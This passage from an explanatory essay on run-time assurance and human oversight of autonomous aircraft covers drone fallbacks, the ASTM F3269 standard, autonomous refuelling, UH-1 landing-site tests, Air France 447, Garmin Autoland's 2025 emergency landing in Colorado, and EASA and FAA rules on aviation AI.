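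Poor awareness also increases the distance from the edge at which the drone must switch. If the position error grows to 60 metres, the switching distance at full speed becomes 170 metres, and a drone 130 metres from the edge when its satellite signal fails has already passed the limit. The designer has to base the limit on the awareness the drone will have after a failure. In this example, inertial sensors would probably be good enough, because braking takes ten seconds and they drift very little in that time. They would be much less help in a half-hour fallback.

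### A fallback that needs to know less

If a loss of awareness triggers the fallback, the fallback can't depend on the information the aircraft has just lost. Some fallbacks need much less information than others.

| Abandoned task | Fallback | What the aircraft must still know |
|---|---|---|
| Landing from an instrument approach | Climb away | Its attitude and a route clear of terrain |
| Connecting to a tanker's fuel hose | Drop back behind the hose | Its position relative to the tanker |
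| Landing a helicopter at an unprepared site | Fly an escape route to a holding point | Its own position and a path it has already scanned |
| Flying the Fire Scout under an operator's supervision | Land at a point chosen before the flight | Its own position, and that the site is still clear |
| Adjusting the 737 MAX's stabiliser with MCAS | Switch MCAS off | Nothing |

The Fire Scout's fallback looks undemanding, but it assumes that nobody has parked a truck on the landing point since the operator chose it. Switching off MCAS requires no awareness from the software because the pilots are still flying. (Handing control to a person is a fallback too, if that person knows more than the machine does.)

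An aircraft can also prepare its fallback while its awareness is good. The helicopter in the table plans its escape route before starting its approach, so it doesn't have to find one after something goes wrong. This route can go out of date, though, if another aircraft moves into it.

For the surveillance drone, an 800-metre sideways error in the threat's position at 10 nautical miles changes its bearing by only about 2.5 degrees. The position estimate may be too poor for the drone to pass the escape test, but it is good enough to show which way to turn to get away. Retreat and escape both begin with that turn. A drone that failed the test could therefore start a retreat, which it can undo, and put off deciding whether to abandon the troops until its track of the threat improved. The troops would lose some coverage in the meantime.

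A drone with several monitors may receive conflicting instructions from them. Slides from NASA describe software for small drones that combined ground collision avoidance, a geofence (a boundary the drone must not cross) and a forced-landing system. If a hill lies just inside the geofence, the collision monitor may command a turn across the boundary while the geofence monitor commands a turn towards the hill. NASA's designers added priority rules, which they called a "moral compass", for when safety should come before the mission and when human life should come before the aircraft.

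### The ASTM standard

According to the slides, this work caught the FAA's attention and led ASTM International, a standards body, to form a working group, which produced the standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. It describes design and test practices that help an applicant show a civil aviation authority that run-time assurance keeps a drone acceptably safe, even if some of its functions are very complex.

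The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer mentions unmanned aircraft in its title. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which is engineers' confidence in software based on how they developed and tested it before flight. It describes the parts of a run-time assurance system, how to determine safe boundaries, and how much the system covers, and its appendices give worked examples.

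ASTM still requires engineers to develop the monitor and the fallback to whatever level of design-time assurance a safety assessment dictates. The standard therefore moves most of the burden of proof from the controller to these safeguards, which is worthwhile if they are simpler than the controller.

Regulators have taken an interest in the approach, but that doesn't amount to approving an aircraft. An FAA employee co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explained the thinking behind the revision. NASA and the FAA also sought the research in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, which applied the approach to the flight and propulsion controls of a hypothetical vertical-takeoff aircraft. However, a general standard can't set the boundaries for a particular task, so designers still have to find those numbers themselves.

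### Refuelling inside an envelope

US Navy aircraft refuel in flight by pushing a probe into a drogue, a basket that the tanker trails on a hose. The pilot has to bring the tip of the probe within 4 inches of the centre of the coupler, the fitting in the middle of the drogue. Turbulence and the air pushed ahead of the approaching aircraft can move the drogue.

Costello and Xu, in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, propose letting an autonomous aircraft choose its own actions during this task only while it stays inside a clearance envelope. They want certifiers to establish which actions the aircraft will not take, because testing every possible action is impossible.

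The envelope consists of a corridor fixed to the tanker and a cone fixed to the drogue. Behind an F/A-18 tanker, the drogue normally sits about 42 feet behind the refuelling pod and 5 feet below it. The corridor has a radius of 5 feet and extends 10 feet forward and 10 feet back from the best refuelling point. The receiving aircraft's camera software may identify a drogue only inside this corridor, so the aircraft should never steer towards one of the tanker's exhaust nozzles.

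Costello and Xu call the cone the "Cone of Happiness". It widens backwards from the 8-inch-wide coupler, and the tip of the probe must stay inside it. If the monitor finds that the tip is leaving the cone, or predicts that it will, the aircraft slows down and returns to the pre-contact point, 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue, before trying again. Costello and Xu leave the cone's other dimensions to flight tests.

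This fallback is well chosen because it needs less awareness than the task. The aircraft has to see the drogue to make contact, but it can drop back using only its satellite-derived position relative to the tanker. Costello and Adams report that experts from the US military services, NASA, the FAA and manufacturers agreed on a similar scheme at a meeting in June 2021. The experts' version also has a keep-out zone around the tanker, which a monitor enforces throughout.

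The prediction matters because the aircraft has no time to stop in the last few feet. Suppose it approaches the drogue at 5 feet a second, about 3 knots, and can slow by 2 feet a second every second (both figures are invented). It needs more than 6 feet to stop closing. At 5 inches from contact, it has less than a tenth of a second. The monitor must therefore assess the alignment several feet out, or some attempts will end with the probe hitting the rim of the drogue.

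The cone has a more serious weakness, which is that its position depends on the camera software's estimate of where the drogue is. If the software places the coupler a foot too far left, the cone also moves a foot left, and the probe can stay inside it while missing the coupler by three times the contact tolerance. The corridor can't catch this mistake either, because its radius is 15 times that tolerance. The corridor and the keep-out zone guard against large errors, but neither ensures that the aircraft connects.

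The scheme also relies heavily on satellite positioning, which Costello and Xu assume is accurate to within 4 inches. If jamming blocked the signal, the aircraft would lose both the corridor and its way back to the pre-contact point. Costello and Xu list sensor limitations, emergencies, hardware faults and cyber intrusion among the cases that still need evaluation. An aircraft that keeps dropping back and trying again also uses up the fuel it needs to reach an airfield.

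All this was a proposal without flight-test data. Demonstration programmes in 2006 and 2015 had already shown automatic refuelling through a probe and drogue, but under temporary clearances and with people supervising.

### A helicopter that chose its landing sites

Flight data for a different task comes from an autonomous UH-1 helicopter. Aurora Flight Sciences, an American aircraft developer, fitted it with software that chose landing sites, and a safety pilot was aboard every flight. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, later analysed 21 of the flights, made between December 2017 and May 2018, as if they had been Navy tests.

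Navy and Marine Corps pilots who land at unprepared sites use a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello and Xu proposed using it as a clearance envelope. The software could choose any site that passed, but would revert to predetermined behaviour if the site failed a check. The software on the UH-1 didn't perform all the checks.

| Check | What the software did |
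|---|---|
| Size | Mapped the site with lidar, a laser scanner, and looked for a clear zone with another 10 metres free of obstacles around it |
| Slope | Made a rough estimate and applied a limit of about 3 degrees, half the UH-1's own limit |
| Wind | Compared the control inputs with the helicopter's path over the ground, down to a height of 50 feet, then kept the last estimate |
| Elevation | Made no check |
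| Escape route | Planned a route to a holding point before the approach |
| Power | Made no check; the sites and loads in the tests left a margin above 5 per cent |

If the site stopped qualifying during the approach, the software was to wave off, which means abandoning the landing and flying the escape route. The missing power check matters because a wave-off may need extra power, and a helicopter has less to spare at high elevations. Waving off was safe in these tests partly because the helicopter already had enough spare power.

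Costello sets out all 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no assessments based on the checklist. Going through them can show that the logic never permits a landing when an answer is no, but not that the answers are true. If the lidar misses a ditch, the slope check will pass and the logic, working as designed, will permit an unsafe landing.

### Safe landings and failed missions

The six developmental flights, at Quantico in Virginia, tested whether the software met its contract. Costello and colleagues set a pass mark of 25 landings without a safety problem, and the helicopter made 33. To test the wave-off, someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone during the approach. The helicopter passed on five flights, and the team did not run the test on the sixth.

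On 12 December 2017, the helicopter strayed outside its planned escape route because the plan didn't match how the aircraft could manoeuvre. It completed the route safely, but might not have done so in a narrower gap. A fallback depends on an accurate model of the aircraft as well as on knowledge of its surroundings.

The software also stopped searching as soon as it found an acceptable spot. On one flight, it picked a spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both met its requirements, but the safety pilot chose somewhere better.

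The 15 operational flights took place at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the California desert, where Marines chose the landing zones. Costello and colleagues count 46 autonomous landings there, although the landings in their table add up to 47. The helicopter even landed in a full brownout, in which the rotor blows up so much dust that a crew can't see the ground.

But on the first desert flight, the software accepted only two of the four landing zones it assessed, and the safety pilot thought the helicopter could have landed in one of the others. Later, Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, but the software treated the sandbags as obstacles and the helicopter went elsewhere. On another flight, Marines needed water at a site that the software rejected because of foliage, so the safety pilot landed by hand.

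The software treated anything 11 inches high as a large obstacle, although the contract required it to detect only an 18-inch case. In the desert, many such objects were small shrubs or tumbleweeds, which an experienced pilot would expect the rotor's downwash to blow away. The helicopter also needed a clear area more than seven times the area its rotor sweeps, assuming an inner circle with a 10-metre radius and another 10 metres around it. Costello and colleagues also call the inner 10 metres a diameter, but a circle that size would be smaller than the rotor.

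Senior officers who qualify helicopter pilots unanimously decided that the system couldn't make the decisions expected of a qualified pilot. Costello and colleagues found it neither effective nor suitable for the mission, although they judged that none of its landing decisions would have been unsafe. The envelope worked as intended, but it ruled out missions that a pilot could have completed. The safety evidence is also limited, since 79 landings without a safety failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 27.

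A looser limit on obstacle height would allow more landing sites, but height alone doesn't distinguish a tumbleweed from a rock. Costello and colleagues suggest better sensors and training images, so that the software could accept a thin bush and still reject a small rock. This would probably make the helicopter more useful, but the check would then depend on a learned classifier, the kind of software that run-time assurance is supposed to guard against.

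### Two departures towards trees

The safety pilot took over near trees twice, on 12 December 2017 and 23 January 2018. Both interventions came after take-off, and Costello and colleagues scored only the landings, so the interventions don't appear in the landing results and both flights passed every landing test the team ran.

According to Costello's dissertation, this happened because the software took seconds to add obstacles to a height map and plan a path around them, even though the lidar detected them quickly. The problem was worst when the helicopter turned in the hover towards its departure heading, because the trees ahead had been outside the lidar's view until then. At a hypothetical 10 metres a second, a three-second lag would take the helicopter 30 metres along a path planned without the trees.

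A monitor that used the same height map would have approved the planned path, because the map lacked the trees. The helicopter had a safety pilot, who could see the trees through the window.

Costello reports no recurrence in the 46 departures after the team added its delay at take-off. At the earlier rate of two bad departures in about 33, that would happen by chance only about 6 per cent of the time. But the delay may not be the reason, because the later flights were in the desert, where the vegetation ranged from tumbleweeds to shoulder-high bushes and the helicopter had much less to hit.

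A fixed delay is also crude, because it assumes the map will be ready when the time is up. It would be safer to hold the helicopter until the software had scanned the whole departure path. The landing software already made a similar distinction on its map, using one colour for ground that was safe to land on and others for ground where it had seen no object but lacked the data to rule one out.

### Ignorance that a monitor can't measure

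Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still contain surprises, but maintains that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. That is true only of surprises the monitor can detect. The monitor can detect a weak signal, an old map or a disagreement between two sensors and switch to the fallback in time, but it will not switch if a false reading looks normal.

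In the earlier example, an aircraft with a poor controller and a good monitor got into danger about once in a million hours. But a monitor can share an error with its controller. If 1 in 100 of the controller's dangerous commands comes from a false position that the monitor also uses, the aircraft gets into danger about once in 10,000 hours. Perfecting the monitor's logic would hardly change this rate, but giving the monitor a separate source of position could. That source would have to meet the monitor's standard of reliability, which adds cost and weight, so designers may be tempted to reuse a sensor already on board.

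Designers can also make the monitor treat missing information as danger, so that unscanned air counts as an obstacle. This would have kept the UH-1 in its hover until it had mapped the trees. It would probably also have made the helicopter reject more of the desert sites where Marines were waiting for supplies. And the rule works only where the map marks air as unscanned. If the lidar scans a thin power line and gets no return, the map will show that air as clear.

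## Which decisions should stay with a person?

Keeping a person in charge can help when a machine misses something. The UH-1's safety pilot, for example, could see trees that the software hadn't yet mapped. But "in charge" can mean four different jobs, and a person who does one well may be badly placed to do another.

| Role | What the person must know | Time the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising the machine to act | The conditions it will meet, how often it fails in them, and how much harm a mistake would do | Hours to months, before the flight |
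| Supervising and overruling it | What it is about to do, and what another source of information shows | Seconds to minutes, before the action becomes irreversible |
| Taking over at its limits | The aircraft's own state, what the machine has stopped doing, and why | Seconds to control the aircraft, often longer to understand the fault |
| Answering for the outcome | What the machine could and couldn't do, and what the person was able to change | Learned before the flight, judged after it |

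Experts can take weeks to set an error limit, which is part of the first job. A pilot whose aircraft is 1.5 seconds from the last possible recovery can't usefully do the second job.

### What a person adds

People can deal with conditions that nobody specified in advance. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes the 2020 versions of a system that lands a light aircraft when its pilot can't, and lists things the system doesn't take into account, including people and equipment on the runway. Almost anyone looking through the windscreen would notice a snowplough there, even if no designer had planned for one.

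A person can also doubt a reading and look for evidence that the software never receives. If the airspeed display suddenly shows 60 knots while the nose is level and the engines sound normal, a pilot has good reason to distrust it and can ask a controller for the aircraft's ground speed or compare the other instruments. This is probably the best argument for human judgement, because a monitor can test only the signals its designers connected to it. But the argument assumes that the pilot is paying attention when the reading goes wrong, and good automation makes that less likely.

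### When the automation works well

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, tested how well people supervise automation. In a simple flight simulation, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

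Even the more reliable version of that system missed about one fault in eight, so the volunteers had far more practice at catching mistakes than a pilot gets. If a system fails in a way that requires the pilot to step in once in 20,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will have to do so about once in 25 years.

Pilots may lose their thinking skills before their handling skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The study was small, but these are the skills pilots need most when they take over from automation.

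In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must then handle the hardest cases with little practice.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls, according to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator (2012).

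Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds no longer agreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The automatic thrust control disconnected too, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One co-pilot said he had the controls, and he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed.

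A stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling fast. The co-pilot kept the nose up for most of the descent. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died.

Unlike the original 737 MAX software, the computers compared their sensors and stopped relying on false data. The handover to the crew was weak because the cockpit had no clear display of the sensor disagreement, so the crew had to infer it from other alerts. The icing affected the speed readings for only about a minute, but the crew never worked out that the only fault was a temporary loss of airspeed readings.

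The stall warning later misled them as well. Its software rejected the angle-of-attack readings when the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and flown on safely, so the handover was survivable. But the BEA criticised the wider assumption that a crew will first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. A badly surprised crew can lose both abilities at once, so a safety case can't rely on them as two separate defences.

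The usual first response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and engine power. The A330 still had its attitude and engine data, so in principle software designed differently could have held the angle and power steady, giving the co-pilots time to understand the fault before they had to fly by hand. This would only have been a stopgap, since fixed settings don't suit every weight or a long spell of turbulence.

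### A machine that takes over from the pilot

Garmin, an American avionics maker, designed Emergency Autoland to transfer control the other way, from pilot to machine. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the company was inspired by a 1999 Learjet crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The jet had lost cabin pressure, and its pilots didn't answer controllers for nearly four hours before it hit the ground.

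A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself after a long period without pilot input, unstable flight that the autopilot has had to level, or a loss of cabin pressure. The safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2024) gives a delay of up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and 2 minutes after an automatic activation. People on board can cancel an unintended activation during that time.

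If the cabin loses pressure, another automatic mode acts before Autoland. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, where there is more oxygen, although manufacturers can change these settings. If nobody has switched that mode off by then, Autoland activates. According to the FAA's notice, the system first checks whether the pilot responds.

Once active, the system broadcasts a distress message and normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds so controllers can move other traffic. It searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the remaining fuel range if that is shorter, and accounts for runway size, wind, rain and terrain. Then it flies a satellite-based approach, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

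Autoland lacks important information about its surroundings. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that it doesn't account for other aircraft, doesn't follow TCAS instructions and won't go around if something is blocking the runway. Recent versions can reject an airport that has published a runway closure in digital form, but older ones may choose it. According to the FAA, if the satellite signal fails, an aircraft with a 2020 version flies straight on and doesn't try to land until the signal returns. If the pilot is unconscious and the signal stays jammed, the aircraft won't try to land.

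These gaps are tolerable if the alternative is an aircraft with nobody flying it. A pilot can take back control at any time by pressing the red disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on its panel. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, Franklin (2021) gives the case of a pilot who recovers from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, well enough to land. But hypoxia can make people feel capable when they aren't, and Autoland has no way of checking whether a pilot who presses the button is fit to fly.

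### Colorado, December 2025

Autoland's first emergency use outside testing came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin turboprop, was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The two pilots were the only people aboard. The emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

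Autoland's synthetic voice wrongly told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that both pilots had put on their oxygen masks at once and could still fly. They left Autoland engaged because they were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and didn't know why cabin pressure had failed. They monitored the system and were ready to take over.

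That account comes from a company with an interest in how its crew's decision looks, and the pilots hadn't spoken publicly when The Air Current covered the flight. But the account fits the other evidence. A nearby pilot heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that fire service video shows two people who had left the aircraft on their own, and that nobody needed treatment.

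Autoland had treated the pilots as incapacitated because neither had switched it off, but conscious pilots can also choose to leave it running. The false broadcast did little harm here, because a controller who hears such a message clears the runway, and the crew did have an emergency. But the tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, and then closed the airport without knowing when it would reopen.

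Whether the crew chose well depends partly on how reliable Autoland is, and nobody has published that figure. Garmin told The Air Current that it had certified Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems, because an aircraft without a working pilot would probably crash without it. The company declined to say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

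Suppose that Autoland fails on 1 landing in 50 and that an able crew would crash on 1 landing in 1,000 in such conditions (both figures are invented). Autoland is then a great improvement for an aircraft with no working pilot. For an able crew, it is 20 times as dangerous as flying by hand, unless they can step in when it fails. If they would catch 19 failures out of 20, 1 landing in 1,000 would still end in a crash, the same rate as flying by hand. So leaving Autoland engaged could be sound, but only if the pilots were good at supervising this particular system.

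Autoland's design didn't help the pilots. The flight manual supplement doesn't mention that Autoland can't go around, so a crew who saw a vehicle on the runway might have lost seconds waiting for Autoland to climb away. The pilots also said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The operator called the system all-or-nothing. Garmin had worried about frightened passengers touching the controls, and gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would want. Letting pilots declare themselves fit, correct the broadcast and choose their own frequency would have removed much of the problem without weakening the system for an unconscious pilot.

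The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator relied on section 91.3 of the US regulations, which lets the pilot in command break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. That seems reasonable given the cloud, ice, mountains and unexplained failure. The FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating the activation and might change training and procedures as a result.

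The landing is weak evidence that Autoland is reliable, although many people read it as proof from the field, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026). One success in one attempt shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is above 5 per cent, so trust in the system still has to come from Garmin's tests. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the landing was still the system's only recorded use in an emergency by October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had it.

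### Who answers for the outcome?

According to The Air Current, if the King Air had crashed, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using Autoland, whether or not the pilots had the information they needed to supervise it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. One of her examples is Air France 447.

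Anna Dietrich, a consultant on certification and autonomy, told The Air Current that a machine can perform a task but only people, or organisations made up of people, can be accountable for it. That principle does not settle which people are accountable. The company that wrote the airport-selection software had made some of the decisions for the King Air's flight months or years earlier, and it knew more about the system's limits than the crew did.

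Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of flight, asks what information and capability a company must give a person before it can hold that person accountable for an aircraft. His company's answer is to keep a trained pilot responsible, first on board and later at a remote station, and to build an interface that lets the pilot understand and command the aircraft. Reliable also designs its system to the stricter standards for everyday use. Suarez's question is a sensible test to apply to the Colorado crew. They had the capability, since they could disconnect Autoland at any moment, but the manual left out some of the information.

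Controllers have a similar interest, because an aircraft under Autoland can't follow their instructions and they have to move other aircraft out of its way based on a recorded message. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, holds that controllers shouldn't be liable for an incident caused by inaccurate data they had no way to check. The same principle would protect a pilot whose supervisory display repeats the machine's mistake.

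Dietrich also argues for fully automating some functions, because this removes the errors people make when they share a task with a machine. In 1992, for example, an Air Inter crew probably gave their Airbus's autopilot a descent command in the wrong mode, and 87 people died. Digital engine controls, which manage fuel flow without the pilot's help, show that full automation can work very well. The argument is strongest for functions that never need to return control to a person. It is weaker for automation like that on Air France 447, which worked until it had to hand control back to the crew.

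### What regulators allow

EASA classifies aviation AI by the relationship between the system and the person using it, and its September 2026 conference paper describes four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1 | Supports a person's understanding or decision | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Cooperates with it and oversees it |
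| 3 | Operates automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

Autoland follows fixed rules rather than a learned model, so it is only an illustration here. With an unconscious pilot, it would work like Level 3. On the King Air, two people oversaw the same software, which is closer to Level 2. The level therefore depends on what the people on board can do as well as on the software, so a system designed for one level may end up operating at the other.

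NPA 2025-07, EASA's formal proposal on trustworthy AI, covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The King Air pilots could easily stop Autoland, but their manual probably would not have met the requirement on understanding the system's limits.

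EASA describes human oversight as including training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough by itself. It also tells authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, a question regulators could have asked about the A330's co-pilots.

A second proposal, to apply this general framework in the rules for each part of aviation, was due in 2026, but EASA's September paper lists only the first proposal. Level 3 so far has only draft guidance, in the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, which also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. This guidance comes closest to the surveillance drone's situation, although military drones fall outside EASA's remit.

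EASA has been more definite about removing a pilot from the airliner cockpit. It commissioned research on extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, there was not enough evidence that this was as safe as flying with two. Its concerns were that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, would have no colleague to catch mistakes, and might need help from a pilot who was still groggy from sleep. Air France 447 supports the last concern, since the captain's return after about 90 seconds was already very late even with two pilots in the cockpit.

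Pilots' unions, including ALPA in North America and the European Cockpit Association, campaign to keep at least two pilots at the controls. The unions also have members' jobs to protect, but EASA's study supports their safety argument. The study doesn't settle the question permanently, because a cockpit designed from the start for one pilot might handle a pilot's illness or errors better than today's cockpits do.

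US rules require two pilots on scheduled airline flights and make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI step by step within existing safety rules. It also warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The FAA told The Air Current that it accepts emergency systems such as Autoland that avert serious incidents if they perform as intended, and that a partly incapacitated pilot may use Autoland.

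The FAA's August 2025 proposal for drone flights beyond the operator's sight would shift some responsibility from individual pilots to the operating company, which would have to name a supervisor for the whole operation. This suits a fleet in which no single person could watch every aircraft, but the supervisor would have to know the system's limits well enough to judge when to ground it.

People who work in aviation are cautiously open to AI. EASA (2025) asked European aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7. About two thirds rejected at least one use. Respondents worried about accountability, the limits of AI's performance and the loss of their own skills. Although the uses were hypothetical, the worry about skills agrees with what Casner and colleagues saw in the simulator.

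### Two minutes for the surveillance drone

In Costello and Xu's scenario, a commander could authorise the drone's rules before the flight, including how many needless departures to accept for each late one. That decision means weighing the troops' safety against the aircraft's, so it belongs with a person, and the commander has time to think about it before the flight.

The threat then takes two minutes to fly from the retreat range to the escape range. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check the situation and overrule an escape, the threat covers about 2.5 nautical miles, so the drone must alert the operator by the time the threat is 12.5 nautical miles away. The operator should have a separate source of data, such as a ground radar, because someone who sees only the drone's own track of the threat has no better evidence for overruling its decision.

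The commander must also decide in advance what the drone should do if nobody answers. Autoland treats silence as incapacity and takes over. A drone operator might be silent because they are content for the drone to stay, are busy with another aircraft, or have lost the radio link. If the drone leaves whenever it gets no answer, an enemy could leave the troops without cover by jamming the link and flying towards the drone. If it stays, the same jamming would keep it there until the threat was within range.
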